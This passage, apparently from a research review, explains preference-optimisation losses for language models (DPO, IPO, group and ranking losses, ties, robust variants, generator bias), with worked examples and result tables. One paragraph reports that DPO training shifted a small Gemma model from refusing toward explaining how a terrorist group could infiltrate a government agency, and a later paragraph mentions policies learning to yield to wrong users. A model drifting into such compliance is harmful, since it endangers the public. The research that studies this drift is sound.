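$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{all}}-\mu\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{all}}\|^2$$

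The first part, *V*<sub>query</sub>, comes from differences between queries. The second, *V*<sub>pair</sub>, comes from picking one pair out of many. Averaging over all pairs removes *V*<sub>pair</sub> and leaves *V*<sub>query</sub> unchanged. In the training logs, averaging over pairs did produce smaller and steadier gradients than using random pairs.

The argument has limits. It covers only averaged pairs, because the other group losses have different expected gradients. It also doesn't apply to best-against-worst pairs, which involve no random choice. And a developer can reduce noise in another way, by putting more queries in each batch. With *n* queries and *K* responses each, averaged pairs leave noise of *V*<sub>query</sub>/*n*. For the same number of responses, a batch could hold *nK*/2 queries with one random pair each, and the noise would be (*V*<sub>query</sub> + *V*<sub>pair</sub>)/(*nK*/2).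 Averaged pairs are therefore less noisy only if

$$V_{\text{pair}}>\Big(\frac{K}{2}-1\Big)V_{\text{query}}$$

If more queries with judged responses are available, small groups are easier to justify than large ones. The choice of pair has to cause more noise than the differences between queries to justify groups of four, and more than seven times as much noise as those differences to justify groups of sixteen.

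### Why the probability of a chosen response can fall

DPO and the group losses in this comparison depend only on differences between implicit rewards. Suppose training lowers the rewards of all four responses in the example by 2, so that A goes from 0.2 to −1.8 and D from −0.4 to −2.4. The differences stay the same, so the losses do too. But at a β of 0.1, each response, including A, becomes about 485 million times less probable.

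The probability of chosen responses often falls in practice, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *ACPO* (2026) tracked it in models that take both images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose briefly and then fell steadily, and the implicit reward of the rejected responses also fell. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses towards zero.

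The loss pushes the chosen response's probability up, so a fall in that probability needs an explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that a single DPO training step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the policy currently predicts. A response that always wins meets this condition, so its probability presumably falls because DPO pushes down tokens it shares with the losing responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that earlier work found the fall most likely when the chosen and rejected responses are similar.

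The lost probability has to go to other texts, which nobody has judged. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a small Gemma model that at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could end up complying.

### Pairs with only one label

The logistic loss in DPO adds to the problem because, when a pair is compared only once, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss. If a judge compares A and B ten times and prefers A in seven, the loss under the Bradley-Terry model is lowest when A's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. In most datasets, however, the judge compares each pair once, so the preferred response has won 100% of the comparisons and no finite gap minimises the loss. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap falls to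 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a target. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes it as a remedy for DPO's overfitting to preferences that are always the same. In the form that Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives, the loss is

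$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At any β, this means the target difference in implicit reward is 0.5. In the example, A's implicit reward exceeds D's by 0.6, so IPO would narrow the gap slightly, whereas DPO would keep widening it. Both would correct the policy's ranking of B above A.

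IPO's target limits the gap between the two responses, but both can still become less likely, since the loss again depends only on that gap. IPO's results are also mixed. In Li's experiments on school mathematics, it beat DPO by 3.2 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but lost by 2.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter one. In *Beyond Pairwise*, it trailed DPO by 3.3 points in length-adjusted win rate.

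More responses per query don't fix the problem either. They add comparisons, but each comparison still has only one label. When the labels come from a single set of scores, they never contradict each other, so a policy can satisfy all of them and keep widening the gap between each chosen and rejected response. Leng and colleagues found that all four group losses produced larger gaps than random pairs did at the same β.

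### What the likelihood term does

The likelihood term is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, applied to the chosen responses. Leng and colleagues use its average per token:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}-\alpha\,\frac{1}{|y_{\text{chosen}}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)$$

If all the responses become less probable together, the first part of the loss stays the same but the second part rises. This penalizes the policy for widening the gap by making every response less probable. The next table shows the 7B model's average scores for α = 1 and α = 0, with β = 2 throughout. The runs without the second part (α = 0) appear twice, at the checkpoint with the best mathematics score and at the end of training.

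| Loss | With term, end | Without term, best checkpoint | Without term, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 48.3 | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Averaged pairs | 52.0 | 45.7 | 11.3 |
| Plackett-Luce choice | 50.0 | 46.1 | 8.8 |
| Set-level loss | 51.2 | 42.7 | 4.5 |
| Margin | 47.8 | 42.2 | 2.1 |

The benefit of groups in these experiments depends on the likelihood term. The term adds almost 3 points for single pairs and matters far more for groups. The group run with the margin loss and no likelihood term ended with a model that solved none of the problems in the six mathematics benchmarks. The group runs without the term were at their best after 200 or 300 of the 1,139 steps, and even then they did no better than random pairs, apart from a 0.3-point lead for the Plackett-Luce choice.

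Leaving out the term also hurts training on single pairs. Without it, DPO lowered the 4B model's score from 27.9 to 24.1, and the group losses lowered it to between 8.6 and 17.5. Leaving out the term did less harm in the experiment where the policy wrote its own responses. There, the best checkpoint without the term scored 2.2 points lower than the best checkpoint with it for DPO, and 0.7 to 3.2 points lower for the group losses.

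Group runs collapse while pair runs mostly don't, likely because groups give steadier gradients, which move the policy further in the same number of steps. Gradients from random pairs partly cancel out from step to step, which slows the policy's movement. This explanation fits the larger reward gaps in the group runs. It also fits the logs, where the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell sharply for all four group losses without the term and held up much better with it. The runs without the term on the fixed dataset all used a β of 2, the lowest value the team tried. A higher β might have delayed the collapse, because the policy could then reach a given reward gap with a smaller change in probabilities.

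The likelihood term also complicates the comparison between groups and pairs. It makes the policy imitate eight good responses per query in a group of sixteen but only one in a single pair, so some of the advantage of groups could come from this extra imitation. Imitation alone is not enough, since training on just the chosen responses took the 7B model only to 42.7. But the comparison lacks a run that combines a single DPO pair with the likelihood term on all eight chosen responses, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from comparing more responses.

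### The memory cost of large groups

A simple implementation of a group loss has to keep the intermediate results for the whole group in memory at once. With sixteen responses of up to 8,192 tokens each, these results exceeded the 80 gigabytes of memory on the GPUs Leng and colleagues used.

Processing averaged pairs one at a time keeps memory use low but repeats a lot of work. With 64 pairs, the model processes 128 responses when 16 would be enough.

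Calculating the pushes in a separate first pass, as Leng and colleagues do, avoids both problems. In the four-response example, with the Plackett-Luce choice and A as winner, the second pass then minimises

$$-0.731\,\hat r_A+0.363\,\hat r_B+0.220\,\hat r_C+0.148\,\hat r_D$$

with the four numbers held constant. Each term involves a single response, so the program can process A, free the memory and move on to B. The numbers are correct only for the current policy, so the program recalculates them at every step.

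Memory use then hardly depends on group size, but the method needs an extra forward pass. In a test on a small model, its gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the simple method, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Leng and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to rounding and batching order. The method doesn't work with optimizers that need second derivatives, but the usual optimizers, such as Adam, don't need them.

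With four responses per query, the simple program needs roughly twice the memory of DPO, so it may well fit in memory without this method. Training time grows only in proportion to the number of responses per query. In *Beyond Pairwise*, training took 1.5 hours with one pair per query and 3.5 hours with five responses.

### Does the choice of loss matter?

With sixteen responses and a tuned β, the four group losses differ by about a point on the 4B and 7B models. On the 32B model, with eight responses and a fixed β, they differ by 2.1 points. Leng and colleagues conclude that using several responses and adding a likelihood term matter more than the loss formula. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* likewise found that DPO, SimPO and one of its own losses performed about equally well after careful tuning, though KTO and another loss did worse.

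Other papers report much larger differences. In the MPPO experiment, two losses with nearly identical gradients produced results more than sixteen points apart, and Liu and colleagues report accuracies from 87.1% to 92.8% for losses that used the same eight responses. *Beyond Pairwise* found that training DPO on several pairs per query instead of one lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 41.2% to 33.0%.

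Much of this disagreement may come from β. In the 7B runs of Leng and colleagues, the group losses score between 49.8 and 52.0 at a β of 2. At a β of 15, the margin loss scores 51.2, but the other three score only 43.8 to 45.6. Testing only the higher value would have made the margin loss look far better than the others. This effect of β can't be seen in the training loss. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes two runs with different values of β that had almost the same DPO loss, but length-adjusted win rates about 14 points apart.

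The poor result for several pairs in *Beyond Pairwise* probably came instead from treating each pair as a separate training example. A ranking of the top two among five responses implies seven pairs, so the policy received many more updates and saw the same responses repeatedly. Training took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for a single pair. The same practice caused overfitting in InstructGPT's reward model. Leng and colleagues averaged the pairs within each query and took one step for the whole batch, and this was their best loss on the two larger models.

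The choice of judge can affect results as much as the choice of loss. *Beyond Pairwise* recommends a loss in which a response's chance of winning depends only on its place in the ranking. On Arena-Hard, the version trained on the top two of five responses scored 37.2% and DPO scored 32.6% with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, they scored 25.8% and 25.9%. The same loss trained on single pairs scored 27.4%, more than any version trained on groups.

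Li ran the largest controlled test of loss functions, though only with single pairs. It compared 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each, and measured accuracy on school mathematics. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, but the test was not very sensitive, since even ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant. Only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points, yet on a 7-billion-parameter model it scored 2 points higher than DPO. Li set β to 0.1 throughout, which is common for DPO but very low for a loss that averages over tokens, as SimPO does. Leng and colleagues, who also average over tokens, got their best results with β between 2 and 15.

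## What should training do with ties and unranked responses?

In the four-response example, the judge's scores don't show whether B or C is better. Larger groups and coarser judgements leave many more pairs unordered. A loss for full rankings needs a complete order, so a developer who uses such a loss has to choose an order for these pairs. The best way to do that depends on why they are unordered.

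### Four kinds of gap

A tie is a judgement that two responses are about equally good, such as when a judge reads responses B and C and gives both a 7. If nobody has compared two responses, one may be much better than the other. For example, a judge may name A as the best of four responses and give no opinion on how B, C and D compare.

Some responses can't be compared. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give the example of three programs and three tests. Program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 is better than program 3 because it passes the same test and one more, a relation called Pareto dominance. Program 2 is neither better nor worse than the other two. Calling those pairs ties would be contradictory, because program 1 would equal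 program 2 and program 2 would equal program 3, yet program 1 is better than program 3.

Finally, there may be a response that nobody has judged, such as a response E from a fifth generator.

| Gap | Example | Suitable training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | B and C both score 7 | none, or pull the two rewards together |
| Not compared | the order of B and D, if the judge only named A as best | none |
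| Not comparable | two programs that pass different tests | none |
| Not judged | response E | leave E out of the loss |

Leaving E out is easy under the Plackett-Luce model. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) explains that the model is context independent, so it makes no difference whether a judge ranked only these responses or ranked a longer list from which someone later removed the others. If E could go anywhere in the ranking, adding up the probabilities of all its possible positions gives the same result as leaving it out. If a filter removed E for being bad, however, the removal is also a judgement that a developer could use.

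### What a forced order teaches

With the full-ranking loss, training promotes whichever of B and C is placed higher. If a coin toss sets their order, the false preferences partly cancel out over many queries. A sorting function that keeps tied responses in their original order is worse, because if the file always lists the generators in the same order, the generator listed earlier wins every tie.

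Forcing tied responses into a strict ranking is a large problem when labels are coarse. If a program marks three of eight answers right and five wrong, the labels give 15 real comparisons. A strict ranking contains 28, so the developer has invented the other 13. The labels are consistent with 720 strict rankings, and the loss trains the policy on only one of them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, measured how near-ties affect DPO. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The researchers used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, labelling the slightly higher one as chosen. Adding the tied pairs made DPO's translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model, and the same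 happened with summaries. The tied pairs also kept the policy closer to the reference model. This makes sense, because if two responses each win half the time, the best gap between their implicit rewards is zero, as it is when training starts.

The same paper replaces the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow ties. In the one by Rao and Kupper, a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to notice. With *d* for the difference in implicit reward and α for the threshold, the probabilities are

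$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues set α to log 3, which makes equally good responses tie half the time. For B and C, *d* is 0.5 and the chance of a tie is 0.477. Training on the tie pushes B's reward down and C's up, towards each other, by 0.19 each. The other model, by Davidson, pushes them in the same directions by only 0.06. With either model, adding tied pairs no longer hurt the translations and summaries.

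These experiments are limited as evidence about real ties because no judge called any of the pairs equal. For the summaries, the researchers picked the pair that a DPO-trained model separated least. Pulling two responses' rewards together suits only one of the four kinds of gap. If nobody has compared the responses, there is no reason to think they are equally good.

### Adding up every ranking that fits

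Another treatment keeps the Plackett-Luce model and asks for the probability that all the known comparisons hold. This is the sum over every ranking that agrees with them, often called the marginal likelihood:

$$P(\text{known comparisons})=\sum_{\text{rankings that fit}}P_{\text{PL}}(\text{ranking})$$

In the example, A beats B and C, and both beat D. Two rankings fit: A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. Both start with A, which has a probability of 0.269. After that, the order B, C, D has a probability of 0.297 and C, B, D has 0.214, so

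$$0.269\times(0.297+0.214)\approx0.138$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this, 1.98. Its gradient is an average of the gradients of the two strict rankings' losses, weighted by how likely the policy currently makes each ranking. This gradient pushes B down by 0.16 and C up by 0.13. The loss doesn't require B and C to end up equal. Once both are far above D, the comparisons with D have almost no effect on them.

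In the three-program example, three of the six possible rankings put program 1 ahead of program 3. Their probabilities add up to the Bradley-Terry probability that program 1 beats program 3, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss on that pair, and program 2 doesn't affect it.

The difficulty is that *k* responses tied above a worse one can appear in *k*! orders, which is 2 for two responses, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen. The lowest group doesn't add to the computation, because the probabilities of all its orders sum to 1. *Mult-DPO* gives an equivalent formula with only 2<sup>*k*</sup> terms, but describes even that as requiring too much computation and uses an approximation.

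The approximation imagines drawing responses at random, with replacement, in proportion to *e* raised to their rewards. For the tie between B and C, it takes the probability that two draws from B, C and D give B once and C once:

$$2\times0.497\times0.301\approx0.299$$

The exact value is 0.297 + 0.214, or 0.511. The approximation gives a total of about 0.081 for the example, instead of 0.138. *Mult-DPO* proves that the approximate probability is never higher than the exact one, so the approximate loss is never lower than the exact loss. The possible gap between the two losses grows as the better responses come to outweigh the worse ones, which is the goal of training.

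The approximation also trains the policy to bring the rewards of tied responses closer together, which the exact sum doesn't do. Even if D had no chance of being drawn, two draws would give B and C once each at most half the time, and would reach half only if B and C had equal rewards. Pushing rewards together is reasonable for real ties, but not for responses that nobody compared.

Yamashita and colleagues compute the exact sum without listing the rankings. Let *H*(*R*) be the probability of putting the remaining responses *R* in an order that fits. Then

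$$H(R)=\sum_{i}\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j\in R}e^{\hat r_j}}\,H(R\setminus\{i\}),\qquad H(\varnothing)=1$$

where *i* runs over the responses in *R* that no other response in *R* is known to beat. In the example, only A can come first. From B, C and D, either B or C can come next, and the program then needs *H* for C and D (0.599) and for B and D (0.711). The denominator includes D although D is not allowed to come next. Without it, every choice would be certain to fit and the policy would learn nothing.

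Many rankings share the same remaining responses, so the program computes each set only once. The number of sets can still double with each added response, but there are only 256 for a group of eight and 65,536 for a group of sixteen. In the coding experiments, with eight responses per query, the exact loss took 26 to 203 milliseconds longer per update than the loss used in GRPO, which is less than 0.1% of the training time. The exact sum is therefore fast enough to use for the group sizes in most preference data. An approximation is easier to justify in recommender systems, for which *Mult-DPO* was designed, because a user may like dozens of items.

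*Mult-DPO* reports better rankings of books, films and conversational recommendations than the Plackett-Luce choice, which allows only one winner. With the smallest model, keeping four levels of film ratings instead of merging them into liked and not liked improved the score for the top five recommendations by about 12%. No experiment covers longer text such as chat responses.

### Comparing each response only with worse ones

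Liu and colleagues call their method in *Beyond Pairs* GraphDPO. It draws an arrow from each response to every response known to be worse. The example has five arrows: from A to B, C and D, from B to D, and from C to D. Each response with at least one arrow then gets its own Plackett-Luce choice, in which it has to win against the responses its arrows point to:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\text{ worse than }i}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

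This gives a loss of 1.313 for A, 0.341 for B and 0.513 for C. D beats nothing, so it has no loss of its own. The total loss is the average of the three, 0.722. Responses that aren't ranked against each other have no arrow between them, so B and C appear in the same comparison only as losers to A.

GraphDPO takes little computation because tied responses have the same set of worse responses, so the program can reuse one running total. However, it does not give the exact probability. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.114 instead of 0.138, because the method treats B's win over D and C's win over D as unrelated. If B ranks above D, D is more likely to rank low, so C is more likely to rank above it too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is a substitute for the exact likelihood.

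### Keeping only the winner

The simplest treatment uses only the fact that A is best and leaves the order of B, C and D open. This gives a Plackett-Luce loss of 1.313, with A as the winner. If the judge named only a winner, this loss is correct, and the other two treatments give the same result because A's wins are the only known comparisons.

When more is known than which response won, the winner-only loss discards the extra information. The table shows how strongly each treatment pushes the four implicit rewards. The GraphDPO row uses the sum of its three losses instead of their average, so that the rows are comparable.

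| Treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, B ahead of C | +0.73 | +0.14 | −0.12 | −0.75 |
| Strict ranking, C ahead of B | +0.73 | −0.57 | +0.48 | −0.64 |
| Sum over fitting rankings | +0.73 | −0.16 | +0.13 | −0.70 |
| Mult-DPO approximation | +0.73 | −0.36 | +0.18 | −0.55 |
| GraphDPO | +0.73 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| Winner only | +0.73 | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

The winner-only loss pushes D, the worst response, down the least. If A and B had tied for first place with scores of 9, the loss would also treat one of them as a rejected response. A developer can avoid this by leaving that response out of the group.

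Hong and colleagues used the winner-only loss with three rejected responses, which they obtained by dropping half of an instruction's subjective requirements, dropping all of them, or reversing all of them. Compared with using one rejected response, this raised strict accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, from 76.3% to 79.4% for a Qwen2.5 model and from 76.5% to 80.1% for a Tulu 3 model, in single runs. Some of the gain may come from the three different kinds of mistake. The responses also have a likely order that the winner-only loss does not use, since dropping half of the requirements should do less damage than dropping all of them.

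### How GraphDPO performed

Liu and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and programming problems (APPS). During training, the policy wrote eight responses to each query. A program marked the mathematics answers right or wrong and ranked the APPS solutions by the share of tests they passed. The strict-ranking loss in the table is PRO, which Liu and colleagues treat as GraphDPO with the arrows removed. LiPO is another loss for full rankings. All figures are averages over several runs.

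| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Strict ranking (PRO) | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| Set-level loss | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

GraphDPO beats the strict-ranking loss by 3.6, 5.1 and 4.1 points. Ties probably explain only part of this lead on GSM8K and MATH, because Gupta and colleagues' set-level loss doesn't order tied answers either, yet it scores 2.4 and 2.9 points lower than GraphDPO. When answers are only right or wrong, GraphDPO compares each right answer with all the wrong ones and averages the results. Leng and colleagues tested the same formula as one of their group losses, and it did not stand out from the others.

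The clearest evidence about ties comes from varying the number of responses on GSM8K.

| Responses per query | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 86.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| GraphDPO | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.4 |

With two responses, GraphDPO and the strict ranking loss are both the same as DPO if one response is right and the other wrong. They differ only when both responses are right or both are wrong. GraphDPO then skips the query, while the strict ranking loss still ranks one response above the other. The 2.1-point gap should therefore come only from these false comparisons, although each loss was run only once in this test.

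GraphDPO's score rises by 3.3 points when the number of responses per query goes from two to four, but by only 0.4 when it goes from four to eight. One reason may be that larger groups give more queries both a right and a wrong answer to compare. The starting model solved 81% of the test problems. If it were equally likely to solve every problem, two responses would include both a right and a wrong answer 31% of the time, four responses 57% of the time, and eight responses 82% of the time. Adding a known correct solution to each group helps for the same reason. It raised the score by 3.0 points with two responses, but by only 0.3 with eight.

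Liu and colleagues also argue that GraphDPO benefits from rankings with several levels, which only APPS has. It improved on the starting model by 16.8 points on problems with two levels, 25.9 on those with three and 36.2 on the 13 problems with four or more. The two-level group must include problems where all eight programs scored the same, because the three groups cover all 400 problems and only 47% had two or more levels. Such problems may have been too hard or too easy to leave much room for improvement. The paper gives no such breakdown for other losses, so the pattern doesn't show that the levels caused the gains.

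The MATH result is also harder to interpret because every method may have taught the model, in part, to finish sooner. The starting model scored only 32.8%, probably because the limit of 2,000 tokens cut off its long reasoning.

All the labels came from automatic checks, so the experiments show how GraphDPO handles exact ties but not how it handles an inconsistent human judge. They didn't test missing comparisons either. GraphDPO can in principle leave out the arrow for a missing comparison and give a doubtful one a lower weight, but Liu and colleagues leave both to future work. Missing and doubtful comparisons are more common than exact ties in sparse preference data.

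### Programs that pass different tests

On APPS, GraphDPO ranks programs by the share of tests they pass. Two programs that pass different tests at the same rate count as tied, which is harmless because the preference graph has no arrow between them. But a program that passes tests 1 and 2 ranks above one that passes only test 3, even though neither passes every test the other does.

Yamashita and colleagues show how this can mislead training. In their simplest task, a small policy fills in a program that should print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The tests are the numbers from 1 to 60, and only 33 is a multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, reinforcement learning on the share of tests passed produced programs that passed 98% of tests on average, but the chance of a correct answer for 33 was 0.03%. With Pareto comparisons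 and the exact sum, that chance was 99.3%. Pareto comparisons never rank a program that gets 33 right below one that gets it wrong, however many other tests the second program passes.

The benefit was smaller for language models. The next table shows the percentage of problems for which a program passed every test. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The MBPP figures are averages over three runs, and the APPS figures come from single runs on its easiest problems.

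| Training | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 |
| GRPO, reward for passing all tests | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 |
| GraphDPO with Pareto comparisons | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 |
| Exact sum, ranked by share of tests | 42.0 | 67.4 | not tested |
| Exact sum with Pareto comparisons | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 |

Here GraphDPO does no better than GRPO, but it beat GRPO by 4.3 points on APPS in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The models and problems differ, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so neither result settles which is better. On two instruction-following datasets, GraphDPO came within 1.7 points of the exact sum. Replacing the share of tests with Pareto comparisons added 2.7 points for the small model but only 0.5 for the larger one, less than the variation between runs.

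If every response in a group passes a test that each of the others fails, Pareto comparison ranks none above another, and the query provides no training signal. The method also needs complete results. Yamashita and colleagues drop groups with missing responses and do not count a missing test result as a failure.

### Using unjudged responses as rejected ones

Adding unjudged responses to a group as extra losers would mislabel some of them. UltraFeedback picks four generators at random for each query. A fifth picked the same way would write the best of the five responses one time in five, ignoring ties, so about 20% of the added labels would be false. Adding responses from all 13 remaining generators would put an average of 2.6 responses better than the winner among the losers for each query.

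False negatives do more harm under losses that concentrate on hard negatives. Suppose E is better than A and has an implicit reward of 0.6. If E joins the group as a loser, the Plackett-Luce choice pushes it down by 0.29, more than it pushes down any other response. A good policy tends to give good responses high implicit rewards, so false negatives get some of the strongest downward pushes.

Recommender systems have long had this problem, because a user who has never seen a film can't have rejected it. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) warns that penalising unseen items produces wrong gradients and distorts the ranking. Its remedy is to pick the rejected item at random from the policy's highest-rated candidates. This keeps the comparison informative and makes training less likely to penalise the same good item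 repeatedly, but it spreads the errors across items without removing them.

Adding many unseen items can also hurt for a different reason. *DynamicPO* (2026) varied the number of rejected items, which the MPPO paper never did. With the MPPO loss, the recommendation score peaked at 0.692 with five rejected items, was close to that with eight, and fell to 0.665 with nineteen. With the margin loss, the score fell earlier and more sharply. *DynamicPO* attributes the drop to items the policy already ranks low, which outweigh the few informative ones, so the result isn't direct evidence that false negatives do harm.

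*Mult-DPO* improved recommendations by taking unseen books that the policy rated highly and labelling them as rejected. Few books in a large catalogue are ones the user wants next, so most of these labels are probably right. Such labels are less likely to be right for language-model responses, because they are all generated for the same query and a capable model often answers it well.

Chat logs carry the same risk. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers treating copying a response as a sign of approval. Users may not copy a response that satisfies them, so treating every uncopied response as bad creates false negatives. Treating unjudged responses as losers is safer when there is a specific reason to expect them to be worse, as with the altered instructions of Hong and colleagues.

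### Guarding against wrong rankings

A ranking can also be complete but wrong, for example because the judge had to order two nearly equal responses. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, add protection against this to the full-ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{given ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{all rankings}}\mathcal{L}$$

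The constant ρ sets how much to distrust the labels. The second term is the loss for the ranking that is least likely under the policy. This is always the reverse of the policy's own ranking, so a sort is enough to find it. In the example, it is D, C, A, B, with a loss of 4.12. The loss for A, B, C, D is 2.53, so with ρ at 0.05 the total is 2.61.

The second term penalises the policy for being too confident. With two responses and ρ at 0.05, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 2.94, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. The method doesn't require identifying which labels are wrong, and it treats ties like any other comparison.

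Wu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback by deliberately corrupting the training rankings. They either swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores or moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They then measured how well the trained model ranked new responses, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the ranking matches the judge's exactly and around 0 when it is random. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were as follows.

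| Damage to training rankings | Ordinary loss | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest pair swapped in 40% | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Closest pair swapped in all | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The ordinary loss still works well when near-tied responses are swapped. τ fell by only 0.04 even when every training ranking contained such a swap. Putting the wrong response at the top did far more damage, because the winner is the response chosen from the whole group. For a dataset like UltraFeedback, an arbitrary order between B and C therefore matters less than a wrong winner.

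The protection has a modest effect. With ρ at 0.05, results are 0.015 worse when the labels are clean and less than 0.01 better in most of the damaged cases. The protection clearly helps only when every ranking has the wrong winner, and even then the model ranks poorly. With ρ at 0.10, results are worse than with the ordinary loss in every row. Developers therefore have to tune ρ, which requires some reliable rankings to test against.

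## What goes wrong when the responses come from different models?

If one model writes most of the chosen responses and another most of the rejected ones, the policy can learn the first model's habits instead of what makes a response good. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. In one set of experiments, a policy learned as much from a fixed pair of generators as from judged responses by many models, but in another it learned almost nothing from fixed pairs. The harm is clearest in behavior that common benchmarks don't measure, such as giving in to a user who is wrong or helping with a harmful request.

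### How well a habit predicts the label

In the four-response example, suppose the generator that wrote A uses headings in 90% of its responses and the one that wrote D uses them in 20%. If a developer builds a dataset from these two generators alone and always labels the response from A's generator as chosen, a program that only checks for headings could guess about 85% of the labels correctly. In 72% of pairs (0.9 × 0.8), only the chosen response has headings, so the program guesses right. In 2% (0.1 × 0.2), only the rejected response has them, so it guesses wrong. In the remaining 26%, both responses have headings or neither does, so the program guesses at random and is right half the time, which adds 13% to the 72%.

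Curci and colleagues prove the general formula. If *p*<sub>c</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> are the rates at which the generators of the chosen and rejected responses show some feature, the accuracy of a guess based on that feature alone is

$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_cp_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

If the chosen responses show the feature less often, the program picks the response without it, so accuracy depends only on the size of the gap. The proof assumes that the two generators produce their responses independently, but the result doesn't require this. Accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the share of pairs where only the chosen response has the feature (72% here) and the share where only the rejected one does (2%), and that difference equals *p*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>r</sub> whether or not the responses are independent.

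A larger dataset doesn't help, because a million pairs from the same two generators have the same gap as a thousand. The average over a dataset can also hide a strong cue. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics responses and 20% of its coding responses, and the rejected generator does the reverse. With equal numbers of mathematics and coding queries, each generator uses bullet points half the time, so the formula gives 50%. But the policy can distinguish the two kinds of query, and within each subject the cue is 80% accurate.

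### What DPO learns from a fixed pair

A policy sees the whole text, not just one feature. Suppose generator *C* writes every chosen response and generator *R* every rejected one. The label then only records which response came from *C*. For two responses *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, the log odds that *C* wrote *y*<sub>1</sub> and *R* wrote *y*<sub>2</sub>, and not the reverse, are

$$\log\frac{p_C(y_1|x)\,p_R(y_2|x)}{p_C(y_2|x)\,p_R(y_1|x)}=\log\frac{p_C(y_1|x)}{p_R(y_1|x)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2|x)}{p_R(y_2|x)}$$

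The DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals these log odds. The policy that achieves this is

$$\pi(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same solution for any dataset whose chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other. The solution has no term for quality, so a good answer becomes more probable only if *C*, the source of the chosen responses, writes it more often than *R*, the source of the rejected ones. The same is true of formatting, such as a heading.

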